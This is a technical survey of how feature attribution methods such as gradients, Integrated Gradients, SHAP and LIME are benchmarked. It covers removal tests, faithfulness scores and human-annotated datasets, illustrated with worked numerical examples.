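# Benchmarking feature attribution methods on real-world, synthetic and blended datasets

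## What a benchmark for feature attribution has to decide

A feature attribution method takes a machine-learning model and one input and gives each feature of that input a score, which should show how much the feature contributed to the model's output. Features can be the fields of a loan application, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Data scientists use the scores to debug models, look for bias and explain single decisions to customers and managers. To find out which methods can be trusted, researchers run them on benchmarks, which may use real-world data, synthetic data built so that the right answer is known, or a blend of the two.

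*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) defines an attribution method as a function $g$. Given a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $D$ features, $g(x, f) = w$, where $w$ is a vector of $D$ real numbers and $w_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ for the prediction $f(x)$. The vector can differ between inputs to the same model. Many methods also need a baseline $x'$, a value that stands for an absent feature, such as zero, the feature's average or a black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using a baseline on the grounds that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

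### The methods in outline

The plain gradient is the simplest method. It scores feature $i$ by the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the input, the rate at which the output changes when the feature moves slightly. A saliency map displays these scores over an image, usually as absolute values. Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Both methods depend on the slope at a single point, so they can give an important feature a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole rise.

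Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \partial_i f(z_t)\, dt, \qquad z_t = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $z_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input, and $\partial_i f$ is the partial derivative for feature $i$. In the flat network, with a baseline of zero, the formula gives the feature a score of 1. The scores of all features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. DeepLIFT is designed to reach the same sum with less computation. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, once each, then passes the difference in output back through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to how much its activation changed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues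 (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found the two methods very close in practice, except in networks that multiply features together.

LIME and the standard version of SHAP need only the model's outputs. LIME makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a small linear model to the results in the neighbourhood of the original. The weights of the linear model are the scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Start with no features present, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all $D!$ orders in which the features can be added:

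$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{D!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(B_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features before $i$ in $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present.

A model usually cannot run with half its inputs missing, so $v$ has to fill them in, and the scores can depend heavily on how it does so. An interventional Shapley value uses baseline values or values from other data points, regardless of the present features. A conditional (or observational) one uses values that are likely given the present features. Suppose that $f(x) = x_1$, that another feature, $x_2$, always equals $x_1$ in the dataset, and that both average zero. The interventional version gives the whole score to $x_1$. The conditional version splits it evenly, because knowing $x_2$ also tells you $x_1$, even though the model never uses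 $x_2$. Liu and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe the interventional choice as "true to the model" and the conditional one as "true to the data". They would use the former to explain why a model denied a loan and the latter to study which features matter for the response to a drug. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) therefore ask anyone who publishes Shapley values to name the version.

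### One prediction, two correct rankings

Attribution scores can conflict even without correlated features. Take the model $f = 3a + b$ at $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, where the output is 2.3. The gradient is $(3, 1)$, which ranks $a$ first. Measured from a baseline of zero, the contributions are $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ and $1 \times 2 = 2$, which rank $b$ first. Both rankings are correct, but the gradient shows which feature to nudge for the largest effect, while the contributions show where the 2.3 came from.

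Ancona and colleagues make the same point with a linear model that predicts an investor's capital after ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The gradient is almost ten times larger for the second investment, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it there. But the first investment supplies 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second only 10,000 (misprinted in the paper as 1,000). They also prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give the same attributions on a linear model with a zero baseline, so only the gradient differs from the others on such a model.

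The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking again. If the baseline is the dataset average, which is 0 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, the contributions become $(0.3, 0)$. The value of $b$ equals its average, so it contributes nothing to the difference between this prediction and the prediction for an average input.

### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named and measured the disagreement between methods. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They also ran six methods on four real-world datasets. One was COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods showed negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked as more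 important tended to be ranked as less important by the other.

The pattern on COMPAS looks much like the linear example. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The pattern was less clear on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP (the standard SHAP estimator) had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were image patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

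Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that very little of the disagreement between attribution methods is error, because the methods mostly measure different effects. They trained a network on 2,000 artificial cases whose outcome was a sum of four terms. One of the features had an average of 2 and entered the sum with a weight of 1. The plain gradient scored it close to 1 in every case. On average, gradient times input should score it at about 2, and Integrated Gradients with the feature's average as baseline should score it at about 0. All three are defensible scores for the same feature in the same network.

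Nobody has shown that differing definitions explain all of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for a logistic regression, and they suggest that the methods may go wrong in different ways on complex models. Their finding also fits the explanation from definitions, since definitions that agree on a linear model can disagree on a nonlinear one. Comparing methods with one another cannot separate the two explanations. That requires an answer from outside the methods, which is the main reason for having benchmarks. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti still list the lack of agreement as a fundamental open challenge in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (September 2026), and they cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics.

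### Dataset, model, reference answer, score

A benchmark has four parts. The dataset supplies the inputs. The model to be explained can be a trained network, a transparent model such as a logistic regression, or a hand-built model whose weights the researcher set. The reference answer is the attribution that a good method should return, and the score measures how far the method's output is from it. Most tests in *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) have these four parts. A removal test has no reference answer. Instead, the experimenter deletes or alters the features that a method ranked highly and scores the method by how much the model's output changes.

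The linear example shows how much the last two parts matter. If the reference answer is the vector of weights, $(3, 1)$, the gradient matches it exactly and Integrated Gradients ranks the features in the wrong order. If the reference is $(0.3, 2)$, the results are reversed. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that researchers have built both kinds of reference from logistic regressions. He prefers weights multiplied by feature values, because the weights alone are the same for every input and so describe the model as a whole. The choice of score can then hide or magnify the difference between the two vectors. Their top two features overlap completely and all the signs match, yet their rank correlation is −1.

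A reference answer can also describe the data when it should describe the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish data ground truth, the features that produced the labels, from model ground truth, the features that the tested model uses for its output. If the labels in the earlier dataset, where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, were computed from $x_1$, a network trained on it can still rely on $x_2$ alone and make perfect predictions. An attribution method that then assigns all the importance to $x_2$ is correct about the network, but a benchmark based on data ground truth will count it as an error. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore judge methods against the features the model uses, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. Lee and colleagues have a similar worry about earlier synthetic benchmarks, where an imperfectly trained model may not match the answer derived from the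 data.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model does. Almost everyone demands it, but *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) calls the term "rather vague" and offers two definitions for continuous data. An attribution is qualitatively faithful if each score has the right sign, positive where the feature raises the output and negative where it lowers it, and quantitatively faithful if the magnitudes are right as well. For $f = 3a + b$, the attributions $(3, 1)$ and $(0.3, 2)$ both have the right signs, so qualitative faithfulness does not distinguish them.

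Plausibility, which is easy to mistake for faithfulness, is how well an attribution matches what people consider important. Ancona and colleagues compared two methods on a network that reads handwritten digits, using an image of a zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, which looks like a sensible clue. Occlusion, which blanks one pixel at a time and records the change in output, gave more scattered scores. A human judge would probably pick Integrated Gradients. But when the researchers deleted pixels in order of their scores, occlusion's ranking changed the output more at first, and Integrated Gradients had the larger effect only after about 20 deletions. Comparing attributions with boxes that people draw around objects also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly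 in which some of the attribution falls on the leaf, which the network may well use even though it lies outside the butterfly.

### The blame problem

When a method gets a poor score, the fault may lie with the method, or the model may have done something that the benchmark's designer did not expect. Akhavan Rahnama calls the difficulty of telling these apart the blame problem. In his example, LIME gives a high score to the patches of a photograph that show a bird's body, but the network still predicts a bird after the experimenter removes them. A removal test would count this as a failure by LIME, but the fault may lie with the network's prediction, because the altered photograph is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the network's training data.

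He finds the same ambiguity in evaluations that use synthetic data or human judges. A model trained on synthetic data may not have learned the rule that made the labels, and a model assessed by human judges may solve the task by a logic that no person would use. He says the only kind of evaluation that avoids this ambiguity is reading the reference answer directly off a transparent model, though he has a reservation about that too, discussed with the trade-off below.

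Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish errors of the attribution method from errors of the model or artefacts of altering the data. They argued instead from axioms, properties that any attribution should have, such as completeness. This approach avoids the problem but leaves more than one acceptable method, as their paper shows. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients returns $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value is computed by adding the features one at a time and averaging over both orders. The second feature added always raises the output from 0 to 1, so the result is $(1/2, 1/2)$. Both answers satisfy completeness and treat the features symmetrically, and Sundararajan and colleagues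 concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". A benchmark that included this function would have to choose one answer or accept both.

### Realism against a known answer

Ideally, a benchmark would have data as messy as the data people use models on, and reference answers that are beyond dispute. In their 2021 paper on the synthetic benchmark library XAI-Bench, Liu and colleagues doubt that one can have both, describing "a trade-off between data realism and ground truth availability". Many objective scores cannot be computed on a real dataset because nobody knows the process that generated it. That process is known for a synthetic dataset, but there is "almost certainly a gap" between synthetic and real data.

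That argument is about knowledge of the data, whereas model ground truth requires knowledge of the model. Anyone can read the weights of a logistic regression trained on real loan records, even if the origin of the records is obscure. This setup gives up realism in the model instead, and Akhavan Rahnama has reservations about that because a method that explains a logistic regression well may still fail on the black-box models it was built for. The 2021 claim can therefore be tested in a stronger form than the original. That form fails if somebody can supply realistic data, a realistic model and a reference answer that is correct for that model.

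## Real-world data scored by removing features

When a neural network trained on loan records refuses an application, there is no reference answer for how much each field contributed to the refusal. Removal tests instead measure how the model's output changes when features are removed. The experimenter trains a model on part of a real dataset, then takes records from the rest and removes the features that the attribution method ranks as most important. If the method has found the features that matter, the output should change a lot. Akhavan Rahnama suggests that these tests are popular because they need no reference answer and make no assumptions about the data or the model.

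Removal tests provide evidence about how a realistic model responds to altered versions of realistic inputs. They do not show whether an attribution is correct, because nobody knows how much the output should change. Akhavan Rahnama points out that there is no accepted threshold for a good score, and that scores can differ enormously in scale between datasets or between models trained on the same data. In practice, researchers compare methods with one another or with a random ordering of the features.

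### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion replaces features with a baseline value one after another, starting with the feature that the method scored highest, and runs the model after each replacement. The outputs form a curve, which should fall steeply if the ranking is good. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, summarise the curve by its average height:

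$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input with its top $k$ features replaced, and $L$ is the number of replacements. A low score is good. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines insertion as the inverse. It starts with every feature at its baseline value and restores the original values in order of importance, so the curve should rise quickly and a high score is good.

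The earlier model $f = 3a + b$, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, can be scored by hand. The gradient ranks $a$ first, and the contributions measured from zero rank $b$ first. If the experimenter replaces deleted features with zero, deleting $b$ first takes the output from 2.3 to 0.3 and then to 0, an average of 0.15 after the two deletions. Deleting $a$ first takes it to 2.0 and then to 0, an average of 1.0. A lower average is better for deletion, so the contributions score better than the gradient. They also score better on insertion, where a higher average is better, with 2.15 for inserting $b$ first and 1.3 for inserting $a$ first.

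Now suppose the experimenter replaces deleted features with their dataset averages, 0 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. Deleting $b$ first changes nothing, because $b$ already has its average value. The outputs are 2.3 and 2.0, an average of 2.15. Deleting $a$ first gives 2.0 twice. The gradient now scores better, although the model, the input and both attributions are unchanged. Sarpong and Commey warn that both curves depend on the choice of replacement values.

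No replacement value is neutral for images either. Gevaert and colleagues discuss three options. Replacing pixels with the dataset average barely changes those already near it, and masking a large region with one colour can preserve some of its shape. Random values destroy more of the information but introduce sharp speckle that real photographs do not contain. Blurring avoids the speckle but may leave some of the information in place. Gevaert and colleagues also mask no more than 15% of the pixels in their deletion tests, because each removed pixel moves the image further from the training data.

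Deletion is also limited because it tracks the model's confidence in only one class. Removing a few pixels could leave that confidence almost unchanged while another class overtakes it. Gevaert and colleagues therefore add a score that counts how many feature deletions it takes to change the predicted class.

### Prediction gaps under small noise

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, introduced a toolkit for tabular data that alters features much more gently. It adds a little random noise to some features, leaves the rest alone, and records the average change in the predicted probability. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) puts the noise on the $k$ features with the highest scores. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) puts it on all the others:

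$$\mathrm{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x + \varepsilon_{\text{top}})\big|, \qquad \mathrm{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x + \varepsilon_{\text{rest}})\big|$$

The vector $\varepsilon_{\text{top}}$ contains noise for the top $k$ features and zeros elsewhere, and $\varepsilon_{\text{rest}}$ is the reverse. A good attribution has a high PGI and a low PGU. OpenXAI rescales the features, draws the noise 100 times from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and combines the results over all values of $k$. It flips discrete features at a rate that gives the same expected amount of change.

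With noise of this size, the average disturbance to a feature is about 0.08. In $f = 3a + b$, noise on $a$ therefore moves the output by 0.24 on average, and noise on $b$ by 0.08. For $k = 1$, the gradient's ranking has a PGI of 0.24 and a PGU of 0.08, while the ranking by contributions has a PGI of 0.08 and a PGU of 0.24. Deletion to zero gave the contributions the better score for the same model and input, so the two removal tests favor different attributions, though neither result is an error. The results differ because the small-noise test measures how steeply the output changes at the input, regardless of how far a feature lies from a baseline.

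### OpenXAI's results for neural networks

Agarwal and colleagues trained one neural network for each of seven real datasets, covering lending, income, criminal justice and health. Each network has two hidden layers of 100 units. They scored six attribution methods on up to 1,000 test cases per dataset, together with a control that assigns importance at random. The PGI results were as follows (higher is better):

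| Dataset | Random | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.069 | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| COMPAS | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Framingham Heart Study | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.085 | 0.079 | 0.073 |
| German Credit | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.026 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
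| HELOC (home equity loans) | 0.042 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| Pima Indians Diabetes | 0.034 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.056 |

SmoothGrad and LIME came within 0.001 of the plain gradient on every dataset. Gradient times input and SHAP did worse on six of the seven, and on Adult Income and HELOC they were barely distinguishable from random scores. The PGU results were much the same. On Adult Income, PGU was 0.071 for the plain gradient and 0.223 for SHAP (lower is better). The exception is German Credit, where SHAP and gradient times input did better on PGI. The network for that dataset classified only 61.5% of test cases correctly.

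Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are the most faithful to the underlying model. Their results support only the narrower claim that these methods are good at finding the features to which the network is most sensitive under small changes. A gradient measures this sensitivity by definition. SmoothGrad and LIME both sample points around the input, and OpenXAI ran them with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the noise in the test.

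The results for Integrated Gradients fit this reading. It agreed with gradient times input in the comparison by Krishna and colleagues, but here it falls in the same group as the plain gradient. OpenXAI's settings omit the multiplication by the distance from the baseline, so its version of Integrated Gradients returns an average slope instead of a contribution. The same two groups appear in OpenXAI's tests on logistic regressions.

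SHAP may measure something different from what PGI scores, so these results don't show that it picks features of the Adult Income network no better than chance. Readers can rely on the table if they want to know which field of an application to change slightly, but not if they want to know where a particular prediction came from.

### Infidelity and stability

Deletion, PGI and PGU depend only on the order of the features, so a method could double its highest score without any effect on the result. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also tests the sizes of the scores. Gevaert and colleagues give it in this form:

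$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\beta\, I\cdot w - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $w$ is the vector of attribution scores, $I$ is a random perturbation of the input, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor that makes methods comparable. The dot product $I \cdot w$ is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the expression subtracts the actual change from it. Zero is a perfect score. For $f = 3a + b$, the weights $(3, 1)$ predict every change exactly and get an infidelity of zero for any perturbation, while $(0.3, 2)$ generally do not. The perturbations can be noise across the whole input or the removal of square patches from an image. Patches have an advantage over single pixels because removing one pixel destroys very little information when its neighbours stay in place.

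Stability scores measure whether similar inputs get similar attributions. OpenXAI's relative input stability is the largest relative change in the attribution per relative change in the input:

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert w_x - w_{x'}\rVert \,/\, \lVert w_x\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert \,/\, \lVert x\rVert}$$

The maximum runs over nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class, and lower scores are better. Two related scores divide by the change in the predicted probability or in the network's hidden layer. On the hidden-layer version, Integrated Gradients was the most stable method for all seven networks. SmoothGrad and LIME, which did very well on PGI, scored 25.9 and 26.5 on the Framingham data, compared with 11.3 for random attributions, all on a logarithmic scale.

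That contrast is little evidence of which method is right. A method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. Akhavan Rahnama argues that a correct attribution can also be unstable, for example when the input is close to a decision boundary. If the model's output changes abruptly there, the reasons for that output may change abruptly too, and the attribution method will get a worse stability score because of a property of the model.

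### Inputs unlike the training data

Every removal test runs the model on altered inputs. Blanking part of a photograph leaves a flat patch that would not appear in a real photograph. Replacing a pensioner's age with the average age can produce a combination of values that no real applicant has. The model was not trained to handle such out-of-distribution inputs, so there is no reason to expect sensible outputs on them. If the model's output drops, the cause may be the loss of an important feature or the fact that the altered input is unlike the training data.

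In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) show how this can happen inside networks that classify graphs, including one that classifies molecules as toxic or non-toxic. Some of their tests keep only the part of the graph that the attribution marks as important and check whether the prediction stays the same. When they did this with toxic molecules, the network's internal representations of the fragments were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified the fragments as non-toxic. This error would lower the attribution's faithfulness score, even though the fragments were valid toxic fragments.

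The same doubt applies to the bird photograph from the discussion of the blame problem. A ResNet, a standard image classifier, labels it as an indigo bunting and still predicts a bird when the body is removed. Akhavan Rahnama blames the network, calling it an "inaccurate oracle". The example does not establish that, because LIME's deletion score would be just as poor under other explanations. The network may recognise the bird by its head or by the background, in which case LIME overrated the body, or it may have responded to the outline of a bird-shaped hole left by the blanked patches.

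Small noise, as in PGI, reduces the problem by keeping the altered inputs closer to real ones, but the test then measures only the model's local slope. A test that removes a feature completely has to substitute another value for it.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) so that the altered test inputs would resemble the model's training data. The experimenter uses an attribution method to find the most important pixels in every image, replaces them with the average value in both the training and test sets, and trains a new model on the altered training images. If the new model's test accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information needed for accurate predictions. The experimenter repeats this for increasing fractions of pixels, and the method with the steepest fall in accuracy ranks highest.

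Retraining separates the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs, because the new model has seen blanked-out pixels throughout its training. But it takes a lot of computation. Testing six attribution methods at nine levels of removal requires 54 trained networks, and more if training is repeated to average out its randomness. Amara and colleagues adapted the idea to graphs and reduced the computation by fine-tuning the existing network at each level instead of starting again, but they do not recommend their procedure for routine use.

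Retraining also changes which model is being tested, and the new model can make its predictions from parts of the input that the original ignored. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason, arguing that it evaluates how informative features are in the data rather than how much a particular model relies on them. Akhavan Rahnama similarly objects that retraining brings back the blame problem if the new model does not represent the original. Gevaert and colleagues add that blanked pixels can remain informative, since their position and shape may reveal the class.

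Correlated features can make ROAR score a wrong attribution above a correct one. Suppose the labels in a dataset equal $x_1 + 0.1x_3$, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and $x_3$ varies independently on the same scale. Suppose also that a network trained on this dataset uses $x_1$ and $x_3$ but ignores $x_2$. The correct ranking for this network is $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$. If the top two features are removed, a retrained network does almost as well as the original by using $x_2$, so the correct ranking gets a poor ROAR score. An attribution that splits the credit between the two copies, as conditional Shapley values do, ranks $x_3$ last. Removing its top two features leaves only $x_3$, and accuracy falls sharply. This attribution therefore gets the better ROAR score, even though it credits a feature the original network never used.

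Amara and colleagues describe the same effect for edges in a graph, where accuracy can stay level as the top edges are removed, then drop suddenly once all the correlated ones are gone. This effect makes their main result harder to interpret. After fine-tuning, most of the methods they tested on their six datasets, including the gradient-based ones, did no better than choosing edges at random. Some of those methods may have been poor, but others may have picked edges that the network used but could replace with correlated ones.

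### Tests of the scores themselves

Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that deletion, insertion and related scores did not rank attribution methods in roughly the same order, though they should if they all measured faithfulness. The scores depended heavily on how pixels were masked and the order in which they were deleted, and scores that were all supposed to measure accuracy seemed to measure different properties. Gevaert and colleagues confirmed the finding with more methods and more scores on eight image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. They also found that results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another, and they advise anyone choosing a method to compute the scores for their own data and model.

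Amara and colleagues tested the usual faithfulness score for graphs on attributions of known quality. Most of their datasets come with an accepted answer, such as the part of a molecule responsible for a property. On all of these except one, the accepted answer received a mediocre score of about 0.5 out of 1. On a graph version of handwritten digits, the accepted answer scored best when it was reversed, so that the important edges were marked as unimportant. On one of the synthetic datasets, random importance scored best. The networks may not have used the accepted features, so these results do not prove that the score is broken. But Amara and colleagues also compared two ways of removing edges, deleting them or setting their weights to zero, and the top three methods differed between the two on every dataset but one. The accepted answers cannot explain this difference, because the comparison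 does not involve them.

Later work has found the same weaknesses. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that rankings by ROAR, insertion and deletion usually disagree. It also describes Fake-CAM, a clearly wrong heatmap that can beat leading methods on existing scores. *Back to the Baseline* (December 2025) uses examples and theory to argue that the choice of baseline strongly affects how deletion and insertion rank attribution methods, as it did for $f = 3a + b$.

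Researchers who propose new methods have started to guard against this. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its removal scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacement images. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area for two kinds of perturbation on 1,000 images, and measures how far the choice of perturbation shifts the scores. Reporting the shift is useful. Averaging helps less, because a baseline that moves the output further gets more weight in the result. In $f = 3a + b$, the average of the deletion scores for the two baselines is 1.15 for the order that starts with $b$ and 1.5 for the order that starts with $a$. The first order scores better only because replacing features with zero moves the output further than replacing them with their averages.

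The method in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* directly optimises the area under the insertion and deletion curves. A high score on those curves therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but it is not independent evidence that the attribution describes the model, especially if a heatmap as wrong as Fake-CAM's can also score well.

Removal scores can be steady when they only have to separate an attribution method from a random order, which is much easier than telling two good methods apart. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (September 2026) ran deletion and insertion on 30 sales series and compared the attribution's order with a random one. The method relies on a random sample of background data, so the experimenters repeated the evaluation with five different samples. The advantage over random order ranged from 0.216 to 0.263 for deletion and from 0.269 to 0.284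 for insertion, and it was statistically significant every time. However, the repetitions did not vary the choice of replacement value, which caused most of the trouble in the image studies.

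## Real-world data with a known or annotated answer

Researchers can get a reference answer on real data in two ways. They can ask people to mark the evidence in each text or image, which shows how a person would justify the label, and compare the marks with the attribution. Or they can train a transparent model, such as a logistic regression, and read the answer off its weights, which show how the model computes its output.

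### Marked passages in text

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven text datasets in which annotators marked the passages, called rationales, that support the correct label. The texts range from pairs of short sentences to full reports of medical trials, which average 4,761 tokens (words or parts of words). The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive and checking a claim against its sources.

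Suppose a review contains the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb", and the annotator marks the last four words. If an attribution method selects only "superb", its precision is 1 because that word is marked, and its recall is 1/4. The token-level F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.4. ERASER also computes intersection over union (IOU), the number of words in both selections divided by the number in either. Here it is 1/4, and ERASER counts a match only above 0.5, so the attribution doesn't count as a match. It would still be correct if the classifier relied on "superb" alone.

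Many attribution methods score every word instead of selecting some. For these methods, ERASER computes precision and recall at each score threshold and reports the area under the resulting curve. This avoids choosing a single cut-off, but still treats the words that annotators marked as the correct answer.

The marks also vary between annotators. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, three people marked each of 199 documents. Individual annotators had an average F1 score of 0.617 against the majority vote. An attribution method that scored 0.6 would therefore match the majority about as well as a single annotator does, and a difference of a few points between two such methods would be hard to interpret. Agreement was higher on e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, at 0.799.

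Some of the original annotators marked enough evidence to justify the label but did not look for all of it. A method then loses precision if it finds evidence they left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting exhaustive marks for at least part of the test data in three datasets. Medical doctors marked the trial reports.

Exhaustive marks still depend on the annotators' instructions. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes the instructions for CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Annotators had to highlight the words in the question that justify the correct answer, so if a model chooses a wrong answer, the marks justify an answer that the model did not give. In e-SNLI, annotators saw a premise and a hypothesis. For neutral pairs, where the premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis, they could highlight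 words only in the hypothesis. A model that compares the two sentences also uses the premise, so a correct attribution would give weight to words that the annotators were not allowed to highlight.

DeYoung and colleagues do not present agreement with these marks as a test of faithfulness. They use two removal tests for that:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

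Here $m(x)_j$ is the model's probability for the class it predicted, $r$ is the selected passage, and $x\setminus r$ is the text without it. A good passage has high comprehensiveness, because the probability falls when the passage is removed, and low sufficiency, because the passage alone gives nearly the same probability as the full text. Computing either score means running the model on text with parts removed, so both have the out-of-distribution problem.

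### Marked regions in images

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, did for images roughly what ERASER did for text. They assembled eight classification datasets and gave each a set of reference regions:

| Task | Images | Source of the reference regions |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 5,000 | Annotators, for 3,454 images |
| Natural or urban scene | 5,000 | Annotators, for 3,052 images |
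| Lung nodule on a CT scan | 5,250 | Up to four radiologists, at least half of them in agreement |
| Pancreatic tumour on a CT scan | 361 | A medical student, with corrections by a radiologist |
| Prohibited item in a security X-ray | 17,654 | Boxes based on security inspectors' annotations |
| Breed of cat or dog | 7,390 | Outline of the animal |
| Human action | 11,511 | Outline of the foreground |
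| Everyday object | 4,318 | Outline of the foreground |

The benchmark covers six attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and occlusion, on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. It scores agreement with the reference regions in two ways. Mean IOU converts each attribution map into a region, measures its overlap with the reference, and averages over the images. The Pointing Game counts a hit when the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the reference region. If a network recognises a nodule by its rim, a correct map might cover a quarter of the marked area and nothing outside it. That map would get an IOU of 0.25 but a hit in the Pointing Game.

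The size of the region also affects the Pointing Game score. A randomly chosen pixel has a 40% chance of hitting a dog that fills 40% of a photograph, but only a 1% chance of hitting a nodule that fills 1% of a slice. A score therefore means little without the score that random choice would produce on the same dataset.

Three of the eight datasets have no human-marked evidence, so Zhang and colleagues use a substitute, such as the outline of the animal, for what an annotator would have marked. This substitute is loose when the task is to tell 37 breeds apart. A person would probably point to the ears, muzzle or coat, and an attribution map that highlighted those features would get a low IOU.

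The expert marks on the CT scans are much better evidence of where the disease is, but they cover only the scans that contain a nodule or a tumour. A healthy scan has nothing to mark, so these datasets cannot test the attribution for a prediction of "no tumour".

### A correct map that annotators would reject

A network trained on the pancreas dataset may not rely on the features experts would, because the healthy scans come from one public archive and the scans with tumours from another collection. If the two sources differ consistently in contrast, resolution or processing, a network can tell the classes apart without finding any tumours. The lung dataset has less of this problem, because its negative images show nodule-free areas of the surrounding tissue.

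For example, a network that has learned such a shortcut might rely on ten of a scan's 100 patches, all near the border, while the tumour covers five others. A correct attribution would mark the ten border patches, so it would have an IOU of 0 with the radiologist's region and miss in the Pointing Game. An attribution that marked the five tumour patches would get an IOU of 1 and a hit, although those patches play no part in the prediction. A tumour detector with no access to the network could get the same scores.

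Agreement therefore measures plausibility, even when expert annotators make no mistakes, because their annotations describe the patient rather than the network. Saliency-Bench also computes the insertion score, which could favour the correct map here, because restoring the border patches would restore the prediction.

Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) draw a different conclusion from the same problem in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for graph neural networks that includes ERASER's film reviews in graph form. They use plausibility to score the trained model, as a measure of whether it is right for the right reasons. They object to calling an attribution "accurate" just because it resembles a human rationale.

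The attribution must be faithful for low agreement with human annotations to show that the model relies on something people did not mark. If the model is instead known to use the marked evidence, low agreement shows that the attribution is poor. The agreement score cannot establish either condition, so a researcher with only the score does not know whether to replace the attribution method or the model.

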